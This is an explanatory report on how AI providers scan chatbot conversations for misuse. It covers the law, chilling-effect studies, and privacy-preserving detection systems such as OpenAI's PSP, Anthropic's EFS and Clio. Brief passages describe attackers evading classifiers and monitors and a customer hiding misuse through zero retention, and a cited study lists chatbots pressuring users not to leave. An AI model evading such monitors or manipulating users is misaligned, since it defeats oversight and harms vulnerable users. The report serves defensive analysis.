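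A ban can also reduce a user's control over old conversations. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI may keep deleted chats, even temporary ones, if it has banned the account for breaking its rules. If a classifier wrongly flags someone, that person can therefore lose both the account and the usual deletion date for their chats. Anthropic keeps flagged chats longer than others, which has a similar effect, although the stored text may also help the user appeal.

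### When a US company searches its own records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies. OpenAI therefore doesn't need a warrant to scan ChatGPT conversations, even if it later reports what it finds to the police.

How far the police may search without a warrant depends partly on what the company's staff have already seen. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that federal agents did not need a warrant to inspect the contents, because the employees had already revealed them.

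The law is less clear when only software has scanned the content. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known child abuse images, but no Google employee had opened those files. A federal appeals court ruled that the police needed a warrant to view them. Other appeals courts have been more willing to let police view matched images without a warrant. A classifier's flag on a conversation is much less certain than a match with a known image, so police who relied on it alone would have a weaker case for skipping the warrant.

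Companies and the police have a reason to want an employee to read a flagged chat before anyone reports it, because that review may remove the need for a warrant. It protects users from a machine's mistakes, but it also exposes their messages to a stranger.

Outside emergencies, the Stored Communications Act also limits when communications companies can voluntarily disclose the content of messages. Courts haven't settled how fully it applies to chatbot conversations.

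If the government requires a company to scan, courts can treat the company as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to its scanning. Because US law doesn't require companies to look for child abuse images, prosecutors can argue that those searches are voluntary. A law that forced chatbot companies to scan for violent plans could therefore make the results harder to use in court.

### What European law requires

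The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to companies as well as governments. Running a classifier over someone's message counts as processing personal data, even if the company deletes the message a second later, so the company needs a legal basis for scanning.

For misuse detection, the most likely legal basis is "legitimate interests". The provider has to show that it has a genuine interest, that the scanning is necessary, and that users' rights don't outweigh the interest. Scanning doesn't count as necessary if a less intrusive method would work about as well. The provider would therefore have to explain why targeted methods aren't enough, and the published evidence doesn't settle whether they are.

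The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, politics or sexuality. A company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to process it and needs a further justification. This complicates blanket scanning, because a provider can't know which chats contain such information until a program has processed them. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. An automated ban might qualify if it cut a person off from a tool they needed for work.

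Companies must also tell people who will receive their data. Constantin cites EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies when a company collects the data, even if the recipient won't be able to identify anyone. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI therefore had to tell European users about outside reviewers when it collected their data, even though the reviewers don't see usernames.

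European law separately bars governments from imposing a general duty on online hosting services to monitor everything their users store. The Court of Justice has also repeatedly ruled against laws that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, though it allows exceptions for serious threats to national security. No European court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot company may voluntarily scan all its users' conversations.

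### How much the providers' promises protect users

The providers reply that they limit who can read chats, record each access, delete data on schedule and restrict what they use it for. Anthropic's tamper-proof access log, for example, should deter employees from snooping and help the company catch those who do. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the chats it preserved for the New York Times case, and only to meet legal obligations.

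These measures mainly protect users from the company's own staff. They do little against a court order, because the company has to comply even if its policy promises something else. Deletion protects against more harms, since nobody can leak or hand over a conversation that no longer exists. But the 2025 order suspended OpenAI's scheduled deletions for more than four months, and the company still holds many of the chats it would have deleted during that time.

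ZDR did withstand the order, but consumers can't get it.

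## Does being scanned change what people ask?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid asking lawful questions or voicing lawful opinions because they fear that someone is watching. For example, a parent who wants to know which garden plants are poisonous might worry about how the question will look and close the chatbot without asking. People may fear a ban, a leak or a visit from the police, and even a mistaken fear can stop them from asking.

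The best-known studies are older than chatbots and examine what happened after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how the NSA collected data from large internet companies. They suggest that some people avoided sensitive subjects for a while, but researchers disagree about how large the effect was and whether it lasted.

Nobody can count the conversations people decided not to have, as the Benton Institute's *Snowden's disclosures about NSA spying had a scary effect on free speech* points out, so researchers look for a fall in something they can count, such as page views. A fall alone proves little, because interest in most subjects changes with the news. A good test therefore needs a clear moment when people became more aware of surveillance, and a comparison group of similar subjects that nobody would be afraid to look up.

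### Visits to Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles' subjects, including dirty bombs and suicide attacks, came from a list of terrorism-related words that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines in June 2013.

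The gap was more than 30% of May's views. Two conflicts between Israel and Hamas had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the analysis without it, and the fall shrank to 24%. Without the article, views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards, which Penney saw as a possible long-term chill. With the article included, the trend didn't change significantly.

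Penney also estimated the June fall for other groups of articles:

| Articles | Estimated fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | 26%, or 25% after a further correction |
| 23 on domestic security, such as government agencies | 19%, or 7% after the same correction |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

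Penney argues that views of terrorism articles still fell by about 10 percentage points after subtracting the 15% fall across Wikipedia. The comparison with domestic security articles is less straightforward. Penney treats these articles as largely unaffected because their 19% fall wasn't statistically significant, but noisy data can hide a real fall. The most sensitive articles fell by 7 points more than the security articles before correcting for the way each month's traffic resembles the previous month's, and by 18 points more after the correction.

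The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later used the study as evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA. Penney wrote declarations for the foundation, and the US government hired a statistician to answer them. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that views had peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. If the bombing had drawn readers to articles about terrorism, many of them would have lost interest by June even without the disclosures. A witness for the foundation had also confirmed that Wikipedia's readership tends to dip in summer.

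Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that the four articles with the highest privacy ratings fit the theory well. They covered improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of some homemade explosives. But people also look up these subjects after a bombing. The ammonium nitrate article had 138,363 views in April 2013, nearly three times its average for March and May. A Texas fertiliser plant that stored the chemical exploded that month, which probably explains much of the increase. Penney replaced the April figure with the March and May average, and the article still fitted the theory. Salzberg objected that this removed a genuine figure from the data.

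Salzberg also pointed out that Penney had counted only desktop views of these articles, while the mobile share of Wikipedia's traffic grew from about 12% to 32% during the study. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), which praised Penney's methods, had already described the same problem. The move to phones was too gradual to explain a sudden fall in June, but it could explain much of the decline afterwards. After a rough adjustment for mobile views, Salzberg found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level. The evidence is therefore stronger for a brief chill than for a lasting one.

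### Google searches

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries throughout 2013. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, some were merely embarrassing, and some were among the year's most popular searches. Almost 6,000 people each rated one term on questions such as how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or a friend.

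After the disclosures about NSA surveillance, searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms, such as "eating disorder". According to *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker had expected no effect, while Marthews, who runs an advocacy group, thought there might be one.

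The researchers repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012 and found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip is an unlikely explanation. The fall also appeared when they compared only the five weeks before the disclosures with the five weeks after. Those weeks all came after the Boston bombing, although interest in it could still have been fading.

Google supplies only an index of relative popularity, so the researchers couldn't calculate how many searches had disappeared. Some people may also have switched to a more private search engine instead of giving up their questions. DuckDuckGo's traffic was only 0.4% of Google's by the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are also a small share of all searches, so switching could still matter.

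The estimate has also changed between versions of the study. In 2014, Tucker reported a fall of about 5% in the United States, but Salzberg notes that a 2017 version with more variables appears to show a smaller effect that isn't statistically significant. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) accepted that US searches had shown a small but definite change, but called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Penney summarises a separate study of searches on Microsoft's Bing, which found that people changed their behaviour immediately but that the changes "faded quickly".

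In their 2017 chapter *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Marthews and Tucker argue that such studies allow the debate to move from whether a chilling effect exists to what to do about it. That is too confident, given how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. A temporary effect of a few per cent is plausible, but the evidence for a large, permanent one is weak.

### What people say they would do

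The studies of Wikipedia and Google measure behaviour but can't show what people were thinking. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys and experiments, although the answers may not match what people later do.

Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) reports the best-known experiment. Stoycheff reminded a random subset of 255 participants that the NSA monitors people's online activities. All the participants then saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State, and said how willing they would be to respond to it and what they thought other Americans believed. The reminder made some people, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified, less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular.

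Random assignment gives this study a better comparison group than Penney or Marthews and Tucker had. But it measured how willing participants said they were to react to an imaginary post, immediately after a reminder that few people would see in daily life. The effect also depended on participants' views about surveillance and public opinion, and dividing 255 people by those views leaves few in each group.

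Other stated responses are fairly mild. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each terrorism topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). In a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, which Marthews and Tucker cite, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. They were describing past behaviour rather than guessing about the future, but worried writers may have been more likely to answer.

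### How to test for a chill on chatbots

Outsiders could study Wikipedia and Google because both publish figures on what people look up. Chatbot companies hold users' questions on their own servers, so they are in the best position to check whether people are avoiding certain questions.

Comparing what people asked before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have the same flaw as using June 2013. The coverage told many people that OpenAI scans chats and sometimes considers calling the police, but a school shooting also changes what people ask about guns and violence, whether or not they are afraid of OpenAI. The court order in the New York Times copyright case might provide a better test. In mid-2025, users learned that OpenAI was keeping even the chats they had deleted, and a copyright dispute gives nobody a new reason to ask about drugs or sexual health. OpenAI could check whether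 questions on those topics fell after the news, relative to questions about cooking. This would measure the fear of storage rather than of scanning, though many users probably don't distinguish between the two.

An experiment would be better still. Gemini already warns users that people may read their chats. Google could make the warning more prominent for a random half of users and count how many people in each half ask about illness, drugs or crime. Both halves would see the same news, so a difference between them would show the effect of making the warning more prominent.

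Some businesses have already changed their behaviour, as Microsoft reportedly did over Anthropic's 30-day rule. This is weak evidence about consumers, because companies have trade secrets to protect and lawyers who read the terms.

People may also ask fewer questions for reasons other than fear. Some, like the developers of the virologists' platform, leave because a chatbot won't answer, and would leave even if they were certain that nobody was watching.

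It is hard to predict whether chatbot scanning would have a stronger chilling effect than NSA surveillance did. Tucker describes the common view that mass surveillance affects people less than a visible sign that they personally are being watched, such as a police car that makes a driver panic. Chatbot scanning is usually invisible, like the NSA's surveillance. But a mid-conversation warning is much more like the police car, because it shows the user that something they wrote attracted attention.

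### What people still reveal

Many people share personal details with chatbots. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini in *Chatbot Confessions* (2026). Users had created public links to these chats, which search engines and web archives had picked up. The researchers used a program to find obvious personal details, such as email addresses, and a language model to find those that depended on context. They judged that 8,131 conversations, or 8%, carried privacy risks. About half of these included something that identified the user, 40% included a location, and only 3% included health information.

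In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter. If users had revealed details at a steady rate, the figure would have been about 25%. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less aware of privacy as a conversation continues. People who have forgotten about monitoring, or never knew about it, are unlikely to censor themselves because of it.

The order of the task may also explain the timing. Someone who asks for help with a job application may discuss the wording first and add a name and address at the end, when the letter is ready. The timing alone doesn't show whether this or forgetfulness is the cause. The detection method also makes mistakes. In a validation test, its results matched expert reviewers' judgments 77.5% of the time.

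The sample is also unusual because all these users chose to create a link to their chat, although some may not have realised that strangers could find it. People who worry about being watched are less likely to create such a link, so the study probably overstates how relaxed the average user is.

Disclosing personal details is different from asking a risky question. A user might freely type a home address to get a restaurant recommendation but never ask how a nerve agent works. The researchers also left out religion, political opinions and sexual orientation as separate categories because people often reveal them only indirectly, but these are among the subjects people have most reason to be careful about. The study is good evidence that many users share personal information despite the risks, but it can't show which questions they avoided.

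### Who stays silent

Scanning may affect some people much more than others, and an average doesn't show this. A 10% fall in sensitive questions could mean that everyone asks slightly fewer of them, or that one person in ten stops asking them altogether.

Security researchers and biologists have reason to worry about scanning because their ordinary work involves asking questions that look dangerous. Some can join a trusted access programme, but a student or independent researcher may not qualify. Journalists also ask about extremist groups and weapons, and a stored conversation could expose a source.

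For people in distress, the loss could be much more serious. Someone who expects the police to arrive after they confess violent thoughts may never confess them, and then the chatbot can't recommend professional help. OpenAI says ChatGPT recommended such help to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A person who doesn't tell a chatbot might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, but some people use a chatbot because they feel unable to talk to anyone else.

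People living under repressive governments face greater dangers than a ban if someone obtains their chats. The search study provides little evidence about them. It included China, but Google wasn't one of the two main search providers there in 2013. People in China who did use it often connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which made their searches appear to come from another country.

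Minorities in democracies can have similar fears. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2013 report on Muslims who avoided talking about politics because of police surveillance. Attracting attention was a more immediate danger for them than for a typical Wikipedia reader.

Many of these people are also among the most likely to set off a classifier by mistake. If they stop asking, the provider will record fewer false alarms, and its scanning will seem more accurate.

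## Can misuse be detected without the provider reading conversations?

A program can, to some extent, detect misuse in text that the provider's staff never see. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced such a system for business customers. This would remove a common fear that a stranger at an AI company will read private messages, but investigators would also lose the text they relied on in most of the published cases. Neither announcement included detection figures.

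Both systems are for customers who want zero data retention (ZDR). The companies wanted to compare many conversations at once, which requires somebody to store them, so they let the customer control the stored text.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August. Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI model to look for weaknesses in its own software. The bank's request still has to reach OpenAI's servers, where the model runs, and the existing safety systems still check each exchange individually. PSP also saves the prompt and response in storage that the bank controls. Automated systems then examine related exchanges together for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past the safeguards.

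When a risk is found, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, and uses those to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can look up the conversations in its own records and may send some to OpenAI to appeal or to explain what its staff were doing.

OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff would not have. The usual ZDR exception for images of possible child sexual abuse applies to both versions, and people review those images.

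OpenAI's developer documentation describes a related arrangement called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off". OpenAI can notify a ZDR customer in writing that a model no longer qualifies for ZDR, and then store that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Flagged content and a sample of other requests may go through automated review. OpenAI excludes the logs from human review "unless required by applicable law". This exception may cover only the child abuse images, which OpenAI has to report. If it covers more, somebody at OpenAI must be able to open the logs, and the customer is relying on OpenAI's promise not to do so otherwise.

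OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The white paper has evidently appeared, since the documentation now cites its appendix. The documentation includes setup instructions for PSP but doesn't give the number of customers using it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* names Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, citing Bloomberg.

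### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after customers objected to its 30-day storage rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of large US banks worked on the design with Anthropic for months. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what data the automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at it.

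With EFS, a bank can keep the records of its Claude use in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the bank's credentials. Flags go directly to the bank, whose staff review them.

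The reason Anthropic gives is that many companies have rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers already have the necessary training and clearance. Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately, so a company could keep the text in its own account but still let Anthropic's staff review flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage.

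The announcement says that flags go to the customer, but it doesn't say whether Anthropic also receives a copy of each flag, or even just its category.

The rollout of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is at an early stage. Anthropic's application page says EFS is "rolling out to eligible customers in phases" and that applying doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic's help page, which already lists a model released on 9 November, still describes the rollout in the future tense.

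| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stored text is | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the provider learns from a flag | Category and severity | Not stated |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement without the text | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review |
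| Status | Set-up rules and white paper published | Phased rollout planned from autumn 2026 |

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the case to stay with the customer and the vendor to hold only the alert. A week later, Anthropic had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

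### How a provider could prove that nobody is looking

A customer that holds the only key to its stored text can prevent the provider from reading it, and can withdraw access later. But a program has to decrypt the text before checking it for misuse, and whoever runs the computer could normally copy the decrypted text from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a computer's operator from reading the data that a protected program uses. The processor encrypts the program's memory and keeps the key inside the chip. Language models mostly run on graphics processors, so those need the same protection. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes extending confidential computing to graphics processors and giving each one its own cryptographic identity.

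The customer also has to know which program is running in the protected memory, since a program that forwarded every conversation to OpenAI could run there too. The customer can check this through remote attestation. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's system verifies the signature and releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of a version the customer has approved. Changing the code changes the fingerprint, so the provider can't substitute another program without the customer's system detecting it.

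Restricting what the program can send out gives further protection. If an alert can have one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts, so each carries less than seven bits of information. A single typed letter usually takes eight. Even a program designed to leak conversations could therefore send out less than one letter per alert, and the customer would notice a flood of alerts.

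Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Someone the customer trusts has to inspect the code and every update to it, and updates could be frequent if the provider keeps adapting its detectors to new attacks. Researchers have also extracted secrets from protected chips by attaching equipment to a computer's memory, and a provider could try the same because it has physical access to its own servers.

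OpenAI's August announcement mentions encryption with customer-held keys, but neither it nor Anthropic's announcement mentions confidential computing or attestation. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in a talk abstract in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these technologies can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Gogia similarly considers such a system entirely feasible and thinks verification is the hard part.

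### What the provider gives up

The most obvious weakness is that the customer may be the attacker. The platform for virologists described earlier used ZDR to hide its customers' requests from Anthropic. If it had used EFS with fully automated review, a flag about gain-of-function research would have gone to the platform's developers, who had built it to avoid such flags. Under PSP, OpenAI would at least have learned the flag's category and severity, and could have cut off the platform's access.

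Anthropic checks who is eligible, so an obvious front company would probably be turned away. For a large bank, the likelier threats are a thief with a stolen key and a dishonest employee. The bank wants to catch both, and it knows much better than Anthropic who should be testing its network and when. EFS could therefore work better than the provider's own review against stolen keys, which were among the hardest cases for the provider to recognise.

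Even then, an intruder who controls the victim's cloud account might be able to delete the Claude logs or read the alerts if they are kept in that account. One affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal group took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Customers would be safer storing the logs where their ordinary administrators can't change them.

OpenAI can fall back on Safety Retention for customers it suspects of misuse, but the written notice alerts guilty customers, who can then stop or switch to another provider. OpenAI also couldn't read what the customer had written before the notice unless the customer chose to share it.

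False alarms are harder to deal with when the provider doesn't have the text. If OpenAI receives a severe cyber alert about a security company, it can cut off a customer that may be innocent, do nothing, or ask the customer for an explanation. The customer can choose which conversations to send, and could alter them first. OpenAI could detect changes by keeping a fingerprint of each exchange. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the text, so OpenAI still couldn't tell what was in any conversations the customer withheld.

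The provider also loses its usual way of measuring precision. Suppose a detector sends 100 alerts, and customers report that 60 were false and don't respond about the other 40. If the customers are honest, the precision is between 0 and 40%. If some of them are covering up misuse, it could be higher. The provider would have trouble improving its detector from such reports, and would have to rely more on artificial attacks.

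Attacks that involve several customers may be even harder to find. The activist who attacked European political parties rotated between stolen keys, so each key owner's logs would have contained only part of the campaign. To catch such attacks, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests from all users. Both companies' announcements mention detecting misuse across accounts but don't explain whether their systems can compare text from different customers. OpenAI could notice that three customers had triggered the same category of alert on the same day, but that is much weaker evidence than three pieces of one attack plan. The companies could share numerical representations of the text instead, but those carry much of its meaning, which is what customers want to keep private.

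Providers would also learn less about attackers. Anthropic's investigators uncovered the virologists' platform by following up one blocked request. If only a customer's security team has the evidence, the team may fix its own problem and tell nobody, so other potential victims get no warning. Gogia points out that ZDR shifts the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it. A small company may not have the staff for that work, as a large bank does.

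Neither system covers consumers. According to Axios, as cited by The Next Web, PSP doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans. This leaves out some of the accounts that matter most, such as the Iranian malware developer's free Claude accounts. EFS would make little sense for consumer accounts, because a lone attacker would be reviewing their own flags. A consumer version of PSP is easier to imagine. The user's phone would hold the keys, and OpenAI would receive only a category and severity. Apple already processes some AI requests from iPhones on servers designed to keep its own staff out, and it lets outside researchers inspect the software. But a company that can't read a threatening conversation can hardly judge whether to call the police. OpenAI would have to ask the user for the text or report people based only on a category.

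### Clio's summaries

Anthropic had earlier tried to reduce how much its staff read while keeping the stored text. Clio, a system it described in December 2024, shows analysts what people use Claude for in aggregate. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and summary. Clio discards groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information before analysts see them.

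Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts conversations, not how much misuse it catches. To protect ordinary users, Clio only shows groups above a minimum size, which would also hide one person planning an attack.

Clio is better suited to detecting coordinated abuse. In 2024 it revealed a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The individual conversations didn't necessarily break Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who uploaded their own CVs and people asking about combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and had missed some harmful conversations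 in which users asked for translations.

To ban the spammers, Anthropic had to trace the group to particular accounts, so enforcement requires more access than research does. Anthropic has since done more to trace misuse to individual accounts. It uses hierarchical summarization to look for them, and its investigators used Clio to find the Russian-speaking malware developer. Both methods reduce how many chats people have to open, but Anthropic still holds the conversations.

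### Checking only the model's answers

A detector can also ignore what users write. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, published in November 2026. They studied psychological harm, not weapons or hacking, and looked for eight things a chatbot might do, such as claiming to have emotions, telling a user not to leave because it would be lonely, or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships.

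The researchers used artificial conversations to produce 47,062 chatbot responses and had language models label each response for the eight behaviours. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. The best detector was a cascade of a simple program and a language model. On responses labelled by the human checker, it had an average precision of 86% and a recall of 76% across the eight behaviours.

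The most relevant part of the study for misuse detection is how Akpinar and colleagues validated their detector. Companies often check a detector by having people read the real conversations it flags. The researchers instead used artificial conversations and existing collections of real chats from earlier research, so nobody had to read a company's live traffic routinely. On one public set of chats linked to delusions, 96.6% of the cascade's flags were correct. On conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, an estimated 76.3% were correct, with wide uncertainty because one step of the check covered only 100 flags. Role-play caused particular trouble in the Replika conversations because the researchers had excluded it from the training data.

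These collections can't show how many cases the detector missed, because nobody had labelled all their responses. In a broad sample of ordinary chats, the cascade flagged 1.5% of responses and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. This is hard to explain, because the cascade was supposed to flag a response only if the language model also flagged it.

For weapons and hacking, a detector that reads only the chatbot's replies would lose a lot of information. It would have the same weakness as Anthropic's separate prompt and reply classifiers, which Anthropic replaced after attackers learned to make each part look harmless on its own. Reading only replies also has a limited privacy benefit, because an answer often repeats the question. For example, a reply that begins with advice on telling your wife about your HIV test reveals nearly as much as the request did.

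Akpinar and colleagues also warn against using their detections to judge particular users or conversations. Their detector is meant to show how a chatbot behaves, so a company can fix the chatbot without identifying its users. But a company looking for someone planning an attack eventually has to identify that person.
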